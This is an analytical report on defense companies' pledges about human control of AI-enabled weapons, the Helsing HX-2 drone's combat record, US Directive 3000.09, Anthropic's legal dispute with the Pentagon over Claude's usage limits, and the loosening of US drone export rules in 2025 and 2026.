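It is hard to tell whether Helsing's pledge has lost it any business. Companies rarely announce the customers they turn away, and the German government would probably have blocked sales to many undemocratic buyers anyway. The pledge makes a difference only when Germany would approve a sale and Helsing would not. Saudi Arabia might be such a case, since Germany dropped its objection to the Saudi Typhoon order in 2024. But Helsing would have lost a sale only if the Saudis had wanted its products.

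Heckler & Koch gave up more identifiable markets, with a policy that excluded new business with Israel, Egypt, the UAE, Turkey, Malaysia, Indonesia and every African country. Even this sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks. German officials had already held up parts for a Saudi factory that made the company's rifles under license, so Heckler & Koch knew that a signed contract with a controversial buyer might be worth little. The company has since won large rifle orders from the French and German armies.

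In the clearest case of lost business, Raytheon, now RTX, removed roughly $500 million from its forecasts in January 2021 because it no longer expected the incoming Biden administration to license a munitions sale to a customer in the Middle East. Raytheon had been willing to sell. A company that leaves decisions about buyers to governments can still lose business over human rights, and it has no control over when that happens.

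### What companies promise about human control

A company that promises to keep humans in control of its weapons might mean that a person approves each target, supervises the weapon and can stop it, or simply takes responsibility for having launched it. Most companies don't specify which they mean.

Helsing's ethics statement says that a person's ability to scrutinize an AI system depends on mental workload, fatigue, the design of the screen and how reliable the person believes the AI to be. An operator who has watched the software identify 50 tanks correctly may approve the 51st target without really looking, so human approval can become a formality.

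In the same statement, Helsing writes that democracies should have control over "the ethical decisions and trade-offs involved," but it makes no flat promise that a human will approve every attack. Its published position is therefore closer to Anduril's on autonomy than on buyers. Helsing makes a firmer commitment for the HX-2, saying that a human keeps control of the critical decisions.

Anduril's executives have described human control in ways that are easy to misread. Trae Stephens, a co-founder, said in 2023 that there should be an accountable person "in the loop" for all decisions that could involve lethal force. In 2024, a company spokesperson told TechCrunch that Stephens meant only that someone should be accountable, not that a human should always make the decision. Luckey has argued that there is no moral high ground in a landmine that can't distinguish a school bus from a Russian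 tank. His comparison favors a discriminating autonomous weapon over an indiscriminate one, but it doesn't address the case for preferring a remotely piloted weapon to either.

Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng went further, telling TechCrunch that American weapons would never be fully autonomous because neither Congress nor anyone else wanted that. His prediction about American policy would not bind a foreign air force that installed Shield AI's Hivemind software, unless its contract prohibited full autonomy.

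Lockheed Martin, a prime contractor, says it follows the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which require systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of the five requires a person to approve each attack. An operator picks the target for Lockheed's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, but the missile can find that ship within a group using its own sensors. In 2020, the United States approved the sale of up to 200 of these missiles to Australia.

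BAE Systems works under British rules. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy calls for "appropriate human oversight," while an earlier British policy paper refers to "meaningful human control," according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. BAE followed a strict version of this idea with Taranis, an experimental stealth drone that first flew in 2013. Its design let it search an area and identify targets by itself but required human approval before an attack.

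Saab set a similar limit when it tested Helsing's Centaur software in a Gripen E fighter in 2025. Centaur flew the jet through simulated long-range combat and signaled to the pilot when to fire, but the pilot decided whether to do so. Because the test combined a startup's software with a prime contractor's aircraft, it would make little sense to attribute different ethics to the two companies.

Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. A customer's military can test a weapon, and a licensing office can ask how it works, but both normally keep the results secret. Helsing writes that AI in weapons should be "understandable, transparent and auditable" but does not name an auditor. The venture-backed firms and the primes make broadly similar promises, but startup founders give interviews about theirs, while primes tend to cite their customers' rules.

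### What the HX-2 does without a human

Helsing's HX-2 drone weighs 12 kg, a third of which is payload, and flies at about 220 km per hour. Its software performs several tasks that people often group under the word "autonomy."

| Function | What the software does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without GPS | Works out the drone's position when the enemy jams satellite signals | Sets the mission |
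| Automatic target recognition | Detects objects in the camera image and classifies them | Decides whether a detected object is a legitimate target |
| Terminal tracking | Follows a chosen target during the final approach, even if the radio link fails | Chooses the target beforehand, and can't call off the attack once the link is gone |
| Decision to attack | Could make this decision, but Helsing leaves it to a person | Approves the attack |

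Navigation without GPS raises few ethical problems, since a drone with an accurate position makes fewer mistakes. Terminal tracking raises harder ones. A person has chosen the target, but several seconds may pass between the loss of the link and the explosion, and nobody can intervene if a civilian car pulls up beside a targeted tank in that time. Older homing missiles have the same problem.

When automatic target recognition software only marks a possible tank, the operator still has to judge whether it is one. A drone that can attack whatever the software classifies as a tank, without waiting for the operator, is an autonomous weapon system. Calibre Defence reports that letting the AI make the attack decision would be entirely feasible, but that Helsing leaves it to humans for ethical reasons.

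The four functions use the same camera, onboard computer and warhead. Software determines whether recognition is switched on and whether the drone waits for approval before attacking.

A Helsing executive told the defense publication Janes that Ukraine would not use automatic target recognition, to avoid hitting civilian targets such as kindergartens. By this account, Ukraine restricted the weapon more than its design required, even though it was at war.

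The statement probably doesn't describe Ukrainian policy in general. *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes automatic target recognition as already routine in Ukraine. Ukraine may have changed its position, or it may use recognition to alert operators on some drones while declining it on the HX-2. Another possibility is that Helsing's software wasn't ready.

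### How the HX-2 has performed

Helsing first supplied Ukraine with a simpler drone, the HF-1, which it developed with a Ukrainian manufacturer. The order was for 4,000 drones, according to the German broadcaster DW. A Helsing executive said Ukraine had by then received 1,950 and used only several hundred, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies test German AI drone as Ukraine already destroys Russian equipment*. In early 2025 the company announced 6,000 HX-2s for Ukraine. It said that by January 2026 it was delivering several hundred a month. If that means 300 to 500, delivering all 6,000 would take between one and two years.

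The HX-2's first trials at the front went badly. On January 19, 2026, Bloomberg, citing an internal German military presentation from November 2025, reported that Ukraine was holding off on new orders. Several drones had failed to take off, according to UAS Vision's summary of the story, *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks*. The presentation listed AI for terminal guidance, navigation and finding targets by camera among the expected features, but the drones tested lacked some of these. Jamming also repeatedly cut the operators' radio links. According to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine, Germany planned no further order until Ukraine showed renewed interest.

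Helsing (2026) rejected the report the same day. It said that the Ukrainian army had approved the HX-2 for frontline use, that more than six units had asked for it, and that the unit that ran the trials wanted over 1,000 more. It also claimed hit rates at or near 100 percent in tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. According to Kyiv Post, a German defense ministry spokeswoman told reporters that the ministry's leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the critical presentation. The lack of approval weakens the presentation's authority but doesn't contradict its findings.

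The HX-2 hit its target in 5 of 14 cases in Ukraine, according to a later leaked Ukrainian document that was sent to the German defense ministry and described in Militarnyi's *WELT*, a report on the German newspaper's investigation. The document attributed the failures mainly to unstable video, a limited ability to pick out targets and stiff touchscreen controls that forced pilots into risky maneuvers, rather than to Russian air defenses. Fourteen attacks are too few for a precise estimate. The results are statistically compatible with a true hit rate of about 13 to 65 percent, but not with one close to 100 percent.

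The HX-2 hit 15 of 17 targets in a 2026 exercise in Lithuania where the US Army tried out the drone, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. Like Anduril's Altius, the HX-2 did well in an exercise but poorly at the front in Ukraine. An exercise can include jamming, but nobody in Lithuania was trying to kill the operators or had spent four years learning to defeat Western drones.

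Helsing may have fixed some of the faults since the first trials. In March 2026 Russian sources complained that HX-2s were hitting repair crews and road teams behind the front, according to United24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet. Later that year a pilot in the Donbas told DW that the drone was fast, agile and harder for the enemy to shoot down. Neither report gives a hit rate.

Jamming affects human control as well as accuracy. A rule that a person must approve each attack works only while that person can see the drone's camera feed. When the enemy cuts the link, the drone can abandon the mission, continue toward a target its operator has already chosen, or select a target itself. An army that loses most of its drones to jamming will be tempted to let them select their own targets, regardless of the manufacturer's ethics statement.

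### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US military's main rule on human control of weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment," which commanders can exercise in advance by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon. The directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon or require a "human in the loop," a phrase that War on the Rocks, a national security publication, calls misleading because people often don't supervise conventional weapons continuously after launch either.

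The directive distinguishes autonomous weapon systems from semi-autonomous ones by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may search for, track and prioritize targets and steer itself. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model.

The HX-2's classification under this definition is fairly clear. If the operator marks one vehicle and the drone follows it after the link fails, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends it to look for any T-72 tank within a 10 km square, it is autonomous, even though a person chose the area and the kind of target.

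Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief in the first and the acquisition chief in the second. They must confirm, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended or else stop or ask for instructions, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before fielding, they also check the results of realistic tests.

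Several kinds of weapon do not need this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects and attack only materiel, not people. An interceptor such as Anduril's Roadrunner would probably qualify if it guarded an American base with an operator watching. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

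Software changes can trigger a new review. A review is required when a modification makes an existing weapon autonomous, or when an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. If the US Army bought the HX-2 and wanted a software update that let the weapon choose its own targets, the three officials would have to review the updated version.

Exports receive much less attention. The senior review applies to weapons that the Pentagon develops or fields, while foreign sales go through the usual technology security checks. The directive does not require a foreign buyer to adopt the American standard of human judgment or to repeat the review after a software change.

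This matters more for venture-backed firms than for prime contractors. When the Pentagon pays for a weapon's development, the first review takes place before there is a foreign customer. A startup that funds its own development and sells abroad first could avoid both reviews, although it would still need an export license, and the State Department could impose its own conditions. No known Anduril or Shield AI sale has happened this way, but their business model makes it possible.

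### The revision that is due

The 2023 text still appears to apply, but it may soon change. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the date of the latest update. On June 5, President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). There were no reports of a new version by early December.

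The memorandum gives only broad instructions. It directs the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers, but also to respect the chain of command and make sure AI systems are reliable and controllable. A revised directive could meet those instructions with stricter tests or fewer reviews.

Outside experts disagree about how much needs rewriting. The CSIS paper argues that the definition should cover software that assigns targets to other weapons, as well as the drone or missile that hits them. That would bring products such as Anduril's Lattice within the directive if they ever selected and attacked targets without an operator. In July, the law and policy site Just Security published a narrower proposal to clarify definitions without an overhaul, because officials and commentators keep confusing terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised."

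Congress may write part of the policy into law. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision to the annual defense bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons that summer (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Panel approval is only an early step, but a statute would be harder to change than a directive, which a deputy secretary can rewrite.

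### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A dispute over Anthropic's AI model, Claude, has tested whether a supplier can impose stricter limits than the government's own. Anthropic, an American company, does not make weapons. It relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but kept contract prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." The first prohibition was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons after review.

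In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, describes what followed. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

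A supply chain risk designation is more serious than a canceled contract because it also keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems that other contractors run. Anthropic therefore lost access to customers who had no objection to its terms. The government used a 2018 procurement security law to designate Anthropic, an American company, over a disagreement about how the military could use its product.

Anthropic challenged the decision, but on September 25, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority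 accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was itself a risk.

In August, however, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, which the government had made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The California court considered the government's motive, whereas the Washington court considered whether the evidence supported the stated risk. The California ruling did not restore Anthropic's access to the Pentagon, because the designation upheld in Washington was enough to keep Claude out.

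On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also says that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

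The Trump administration has made its position general policy. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or substantially change an AI system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, though agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, said there was "absolutely no question" that the Anthropic dispute prompted the memorandum (Freedberg, 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*).

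Freedberg says the memorandum orders an end to contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses the company's AI. The text is narrower. It deals mainly with a supplier's practical ability to interfere with a system, and one refused contract term may not amount to a repeated pattern. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly distinguishes who controls a deployed system from what the system may lawfully do, and says the ban on disabling systems settles only who controls them.

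The case is a limited guide to the arms trade. Claude is a general-purpose model that the Pentagon could replace with a competitor's, and the law at issue governs American procurement. Helsing's pledge restricts sales rather than use, and declining to sell to a government is legally much simpler than controlling what it does with a product it already uses.

Still, the dispute gives American suppliers a strong commercial reason to adopt Anduril's position. A company that leaves decisions about use to elected governments gives the Pentagon no contract term to object to. Exclusion from a dominant customer's systems would seriously harm a startup, especially if its valuation assumes rapid growth.

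Foreign buyers have less protection against a supplier's restrictions. The June memorandum covers systems the US government uses, so it doesn't stop an American company from limiting what Poland or Taiwan may do with its software. Those governments could demand a similar clause in their contracts, but they have less to spend than the Pentagon and fewer alternatives if the supplier refuses. American export law may also prevent the supplier from giving them the control they want.

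## How the United States loosened drone export rules in 2025 and 2026

Most changes to American export rules since April 2025 have made drones easier to sell abroad. President Trump issued two executive orders on arms sales, the State Department stopped treating large drones as missiles, and the Commerce Department allowed exports of many civilian drones without a license. These changes didn't require a new act of Congress, so a later president could reverse them without one. The changes did little for the weapons Anduril exports, because most were already small enough to avoid the strictest missile rules and were military products outside the Commerce Department's rules.

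### Reviewing drones like fighter jets

American officials used to apply the MTCR's "strong presumption to deny" to foreign governments' requests for Category I drones, the largest class. They refused a request unless somebody showed why it deserved an exception, whereas they weigh the case for and against selling an ordinary weapon. The Congressional Research Service names Britain, France, Germany and Italy as recipients of American Category I drones, and all four belong to the regime.

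A fighter jet can deliver a nuclear weapon too, but the MTCR doesn't cover crewed aircraft. The United States could therefore sell a country F-16s more easily than Reapers, although an F-16 carries a much heavier load.

The first Trump administration made its 2020 exception for drones slower than 800 km per hour after talks with the other partners on a similar proposal failed. That proposal would have left cruise missiles and complete drone factories under the old rules. The exception covered sales under both ITAR and EAR, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Eases Export Controls on Drones*, and President Biden kept it.

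On September 15, 2025, the State Department went further, saying it would review requests for drones case by case under the president's general policy on arms transfers, much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft. For large drones of any speed, officials now start from that review rather than a presumption of denial. The United States stayed in the MTCR, which the department still called an important part of American policy, and kept the existing requirements for licenses and notice to Congress.

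It is unclear how much the MQ-9 gained from this. The MQ-9 family, which includes the Reaper and the newer MQ-9B, has propellers and flies far slower than 800 km per hour, so the 2020 exception could already cover it. The State Department approved MQ-9Bs for Qatar six months before the new policy. The policy more clearly benefits large jet-powered drones meant to keep up with fighters.

Al-Monitor's *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025), a Reuters story, names General Atomics, Kratos and Anduril as makers that stand to gain. Kratos is a publicly traded American company that builds jet drones. Anduril would presumably benefit through Fury, its uncrewed jet, if Fury can carry enough to count as Category I. The reinterpretation changed little for Anduril's much smaller Altius and Barracuda-500, which never faced the presumption of denial.

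The administration's main argument was competition. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, quotes a State Department note to congressional committees that promised faster decisions and "new markets for the U.S." An unnamed official told Reuters that the United States had been ceding the market to Turkey and China. This argument has some merit. Jordan bought Chinese drones after Washington turned it down, and Turkey built its own. When a refused buyer turns to China instead, the refusal does not limit the spread of drones, and the United States loses its say over how the buyer uses them.

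Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing export rules for drones could help legitimize a later decision to relax them for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads. Militaries increasingly use those missiles in ordinary combat, so an exporter could make the same case for them. The older fear that a buyer would turn a drone into a cruise missile looks weaker. RAND reports in 2014 and 2018 played down that risk, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether any country was acquiring drones for that purpose. Van Diepen's concern depends on how other governments use the American example, which the United States can't control by reviewing its own drone exports the way it reviews fighter jet exports.

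The new policy also leaves the government wide discretion to refuse exports. Reuters reported that, at the time of the announcement, the United States was still not giving or selling large drones to Ukraine because it feared Russia would capture the technology.

### What became of the Saudi order

Saudi Arabia was supposed to be the first big customer. Al-Monitor reported that the September decision would allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones, which the kingdom had requested that spring.

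The size of the order has not been settled. In May 2025, a General Atomics spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that the company was discussing up to 200 aircraft as part of the $142 billion in arms deals Trump had announced on a visit to the Gulf. By November, the talks covered up to 130 MQ-9Bs and 200 Gambits, the company's uncrewed jets, according to Breaking Defense's *Saudis could buy up to 200 CCA drones, in addition to MQ-9s*. David Alexander, who runs General Atomics' aircraft business, said the deal was "still in the works."

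The Saudi drone purchase was still unsigned after the Riyadh arms show in February 2026. Shephard Media's *Middle East UAV market underscored by $17bn in unsigned deals* ranks it as the largest of the region's open drone purchases. No contract or notice to Congress appears to have followed by early December. In September 2026, the State Department approved a possible $24.3 billion sale of F-35s to the kingdom, according to Reuters' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026). If Washington was ready to sell the Saudis its most advanced export fighter, the missile rules were probably not holding up the sale of a propeller drone. Price, the mix of aircraft and the division of the work are likelier reasons, though neither side has said so.

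Alexander said the Gambit deal would include production in Saudi Arabia, and that an order this large made local content affordable. Production there could conflict with the MTCR's ban on exporting factories for Category I systems, which the United States never proposed to change. The ban is easy to reconcile with a Saudi plant that makes brackets and wiring, but not with one designed to build whole MQ-9Bs.

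The United Arab Emirates has waited even longer. The first Trump administration approved its purchase of MQ-9Bs in 2020, and the deal was once tied to a proposed F-35 sale. General Atomics expected the UAE to sign in February 2025, but it did not. Alexander said in November that some remaining conditions had just been removed, and that the offer included fitting the drones with five weapons made by EDGE, Anduril's partner in Abu Dhabi. After six years and two relaxations of the MTCR rules, sales of large drones to the Gulf's two keenest buyers are still mostly under negotiation.

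### Two executive orders on arms sales

Executive Order 14268, of April 9, 2025, aimed mainly to speed up arms sales. It directed federal departments to list priority partners and weapons and to plan a single electronic system for tracking sales. It also directed the State Department to reconsider the MTCR limits on Category I systems, which the department did five months later.

The order reinstated the 2018 arms transfer policy, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. This was its most important effect on who can buy. Biden's 2023 policy had ruled out a sale if officials judged it "more likely than not" that the buyer would use the weapons in serious violations of international law. The 2018 policy requires a refusal only if the government has actual knowledge that the buyer will use them for atrocities such as genocide. Officials may still refuse for other reasons, including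 human rights, but they are required to refuse in far fewer cases. Since September 2025, they have reviewed requests for large drones under this more permissive policy.

The White House's *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026), issued as Executive Order 14383 on February 6, 2026, says that the United States will use "foreign purchases and capital" to expand production at home. It also gives the departments a series of tasks, with deadlines counted from that date.

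| Task | Deadline | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force to coordinate the strategy | March 8, 2026 | – |
| Plan to shorten third-party transfer reviews | April 7, 2026 | The president |
| Plan for working with industry | April 7, 2026 | The president |
| Criteria for enhanced end-use monitoring | May 7, 2026 | Not stated |
| Sales catalog of weapons to promote | June 6, 2026 | The president |
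| First quarterly figures on sales and licenses | June 6, 2026 | The public |

Only the quarterly figures have to be public. The catalog and the two plans go to the president, so outsiders might not learn whether the departments met those deadlines.

Under one clause aimed at companies like Anduril, arms sales will support the Pentagon's efforts to promote competition by "incentivizing new entrants and nontraditional defense companies." In procurement law, a nontraditional company is roughly one that has not recently held a contract under the Pentagon's full cost-accounting rules. The clause provides no quota, faster licensing or funding, so its value depends on how officials use it.

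It is most likely to matter in the catalog, which will list weapons that the United States "shall encourage" allies to buy. A startup with a few salespeople abroad has more to gain from an embassy's help than Lockheed Martin does. *New Trump Strategy Promotes U.S. Arms Industry* (Abramson and Klare, 2026) quotes a newspaper article from that month in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio hinted at what belongs in the catalog. They said partners should be able to buy the most advanced systems and also "good enough systems that are inexpensive and more rapidly produced," a description that roughly fits the Barracuda.

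The order fits Anduril's business less well in another respect, because it is meant to use foreign money to build American factories, while Anduril is offering Poland and the UAE factories of their own. An official who took the text literally might promote Barracudas made in Ohio but be less willing to promote those made in Bydgoszcz, Poland.

Enhanced end-use monitoring is the stricter of the two levels of checks on delivered weapons, with special rules for storage and accounting. The order calls for "clear criteria" for which weapons need it, and for a group to coordinate the checks that three departments now make separately. It does not specify whether more or fewer weapons will qualify. Cheap attack drones are an awkward case for any criteria because counting several hundred of them by serial number is a lot of work, each one is destroyed when used, and they are much easier to smuggle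 than a fighter jet.

The order calls the process for third-party transfers "onerous" and asks for a plan to reduce it, with "due consideration to technology security risks." A lighter process would help governments that want to pass American weapons to another country, as Britain did when it bought Altius drones for Ukraine. It would also help a foreign factory, such as the one planned in the UAE, that wanted to sell outside its approved territory.

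The order also changed who notifies Congress of arms sales. The Pentagon's sales agency notified Congress of Anduril's Altius sale to Taiwan in 2024, but the State Department is now responsible for notices of both government-to-government and commercial sales. The thresholds and waiting periods stayed the same. The administration weakened Congress more the week before the order, in January 2026, when it formally notified Congress of $6 billion in sales to Israel without respecting the informal review by committee leaders, Congress's most effective check. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, accused Trump of disregarding Congress as a coequal branch.

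### Objections to the strategy

The Stimson Center argues that Executive Order 14383 reverses the priorities of American arms transfer policy. Every such policy since 1995 has considered the health of the defense industry, but none before this order made it the main goal. The order mentions foreign policy only briefly, and Stimson asks what officials will do when a sale would help a manufacturer but harm the buyer's region.

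The strategy's text mostly supports Stimson's assessment. Three of its four objectives concern production, supply chains and backlogs. The fourth favors partners that spend on their own defense, matter to American military plans because of their location or role, or contribute to American economic security. Foreign policy therefore has a somewhat larger role than Stimson suggests, but these criteria don't include how a buyer treats its own people or its neighbors.

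Abramson and Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, focus on the order's failure to mention human rights. The new monitoring group appears to be looking for diverted weapons rather than misused ones, so a government that bombed civilians with its drones would pass as long as it had not let the drones be diverted. The order does not repeal anything, though. The 2018 policy and the statutes on arms exports still apply, so the omission signals priorities to officials more than it changes what they may approve.

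Stimson also doubts that the strategy will sell weapons. Washington has threatened some of its oldest allies, which now have to weigh the risk of depending on American equipment. Simpler paperwork won't reassure a government that is worried about being cut off. Spain dropped plans to buy F-35s in 2025, and Canada has been reviewing its own purchase.

Stimson's complaint about transparency is also fair. The order's section on "accountability and transparency" requires figures on how fast the government processes sales. Those will be useful to a company waiting for a license, but the public won't learn from them which sales the government approved or why.

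### What the Commerce Department released

A third executive order, 14307 of June 2025, directed the Commerce Department to speed up exports of American civilian drones to friendly countries. The department did so in two steps, in January and August 2026.

Before then, the rules covered most commercial drones that can fly out of their operator's sight. Exporting a drone that could stay in the air for an hour, or for 30 minutes if it could also handle strong gusts, required a license or a special exception for every country except Australia, Britain and Canada.

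The January rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), made two modest changes. Companies could now export drones with an endurance of 30 minutes to an hour to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement without a license. Drones that can fly 300 km or more, or that carry large spraying tanks, became eligible for an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which lets a company ship to close allies if it follows notification and reporting rules. Drones that meet the MTCR's Category I threshold are not eligible. The countries covered by the first change include India, Japan and Turkey, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Recent Updates to U.S. Export Control Regulations Further Ease UAV Restrictions* (2026), while the second change excludes Taiwan and Israel. The department expected the whole rule to reduce license applications by 30 a year.

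The August rule changed much more. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce office that runs these controls, dropped the wind test and raised the threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes of endurance to three hours. Exporters can now send civilian drones with less than three hours of endurance to most of the world without a license. The table assumes a drone that can fly out of its operator's sight, has no restricted sensors and, except in the last row, has a range under 300 km.

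| Civilian drone | Before 2026 | After January 2026 | After August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes' endurance | Few controls | Few controls | Few controls, but new limits on military users in some countries |
| 45 minutes, handles strong gusts | License or exception needed outside Australia, Britain and Canada | Free to most Wassenaar members | Free to most countries |
| Two hours | License or exception needed outside the same three | Unchanged | Free to most countries |
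| Five hours | License or exception needed outside the same three | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Range of 300 km or more, below Category I | License needed outside the same three | Exception for close allies | Exception for close allies |

The United States also loosened the rules for drone software and technical data. A company that sells a drone with a two-hour flight time can generally send its customer a software update or share related engineering data without a license. National security controls still apply to software and technical data for longer-flying drones.

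According to the summary in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls for Drones Eased Again*, the bureau believes controls should focus on what could help an adversary rather than on what anyone can already buy. This is hard to dispute for a camera drone that flies for 45 minutes, since Chinese companies sell them all over the world. It is less clear for a drone that flies for nearly three hours, because soldiers in Ukraine have turned far less capable civilian drones into bombers and spotters.

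The rule addresses that problem in three ways. First, it keeps the national security controls on any drone with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation sensors, however short its flight, so that nobody can get a restricted camera by buying a cheap drone that carries one. Second, exporters dealing with Burma, Cambodia, China, Iraq, Nicaragua or Venezuela must make sure the drone is not for a military user or purpose, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This tightens the rules, because it covers some very short-endurance drones that were previously on no specific control list. Third, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria remain closed to drone exports.

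Armies elsewhere face no such restriction. Without a license, an American company can in principle sell the Emirati military an unmodified drone that can fly for two hours, and the buyer won't need American permission to re-export it to most other countries. This gap matters given what the UAE has allegedly sent to Sudan, though it is small compared with the howitzers and guided bombs.

The third safeguard concerns drones designed for soldiers. The bureau said that a drone with any feature added for a military customer, but not included for civilian buyers, should go through review as a military aircraft. That category, which the law firm Steptoe describes in detail, covers military drones that are not sensitive enough for the Munitions List. The bureau gave reconnaissance, surveillance and combat support as examples of what might put a drone in the category. Exporters can now ship these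 drones under the exception for close allies, but only if the bureau has approved the specific model and the buyer meets extra conditions. The rule also eased controls on minor parts, including propellers, cables, carrying cases and battery chargers.

This makes it harder to treat Anduril's Omen as an ordinary civilian aircraft. Under the bureau's guidance, a version built for surveillance or air defense sensing would at least need review as a military drone. The exception would not apply to sales to the UAE, which is not on the list of close allies.

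Makers of small civilian drones, such as Skydio, benefit most, provided their cameras are not on the restricted list. Some startups may also benefit when they sell unarmed products. The new threshold does not help Shield AI's V-BAT, which can fly for much longer than three hours, but a military surveillance drone that falls outside the Munitions List could use the allied exception. Wilson Sonsini notes that the rule does not affect drones controlled under ITAR, and attack drones such as the Altius-600M are in that category.

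### Smaller changes to ITAR

The State Department has revised ITAR several times since 2025, but the regulations still cover armed drones. A rule that took effect on September 15, 2025, the day of the MTCR announcement, loosened some controls and tightened others. According to Holland & Knight (2025), it removed certain anti-jamming systems from one Munitions List entry, although another entry still covers some of them. It also added the MQ-25 and RQ-170 drones to the aircraft whose specially designed parts ITAR controls.

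The same rule kept controls on uncrewed submarines weighing more than 3,000 pounds that are "designed to operate without human interaction" for over 24 hours or 70 nautical miles. The State Department (2025) cited their potential as weapons, but added a license exemption for certain activities. Anduril's Ghost Shark appears to fit the description. The criteria are unusual because they include how long a machine can run without people, while most export controls are based on range and payload. They do not include whether the vessel can choose a target. On September 18, 2026, the department narrowed these controls for certain underwater vehicles, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

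In August 2026 the State Department also decided that a civilian airliner should not fall under ITAR just because it carries missile defenses. *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) argues that such equipment only protects the people on board and that the old rule put American repair companies at a disadvantage. The change expressly excludes uncrewed aircraft.

The ITAR change that may help Anduril most is an exemption for Australia and Britain that isn't specific to drones. It lets approved companies and agencies in the two countries receive many defense items without a license, apart from a list of excluded technologies. The State Department's final rule on the exemption also added a separate exemption for some reexports and retransfers. Both countries are Anduril customers, and engineers working across the United States, Australia and Britain can share more technical data without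 waiting for approval. Taiwan, Kuwait and Poland have no equivalent exemption.

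## What the companies lobby for and what they have obtained

General Atomics got most of what it wanted when the State Department relaxed its review of large drones in September 2025. Anduril wants a bigger change, looser export rules for cheap weapons, and has obtained little of it so far. It spends much less on lobbying than General Atomics or the prime contractors.

### Lobbying budgets

American law requires companies to report their federal lobbying costs every quarter. Anduril (2026) reported $460,000 for April to June 2026. Shield AI reported $350,000 for the same three months, according to Legis1, a service that summarizes lobbying filings. Lockheed Martin spent $3.91 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to the data company Quiver Quantitative.

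| Company | 2025 | 2026 so far | Lobbying per $1 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | – | $460,000 (second quarter) | About $430 |
| Shield AI | – | $350,000 (second quarter) | About $2,600 |
| Palantir | About $6.0 million | $4.06 million (first half) | About $4,300, counting only arms revenue |
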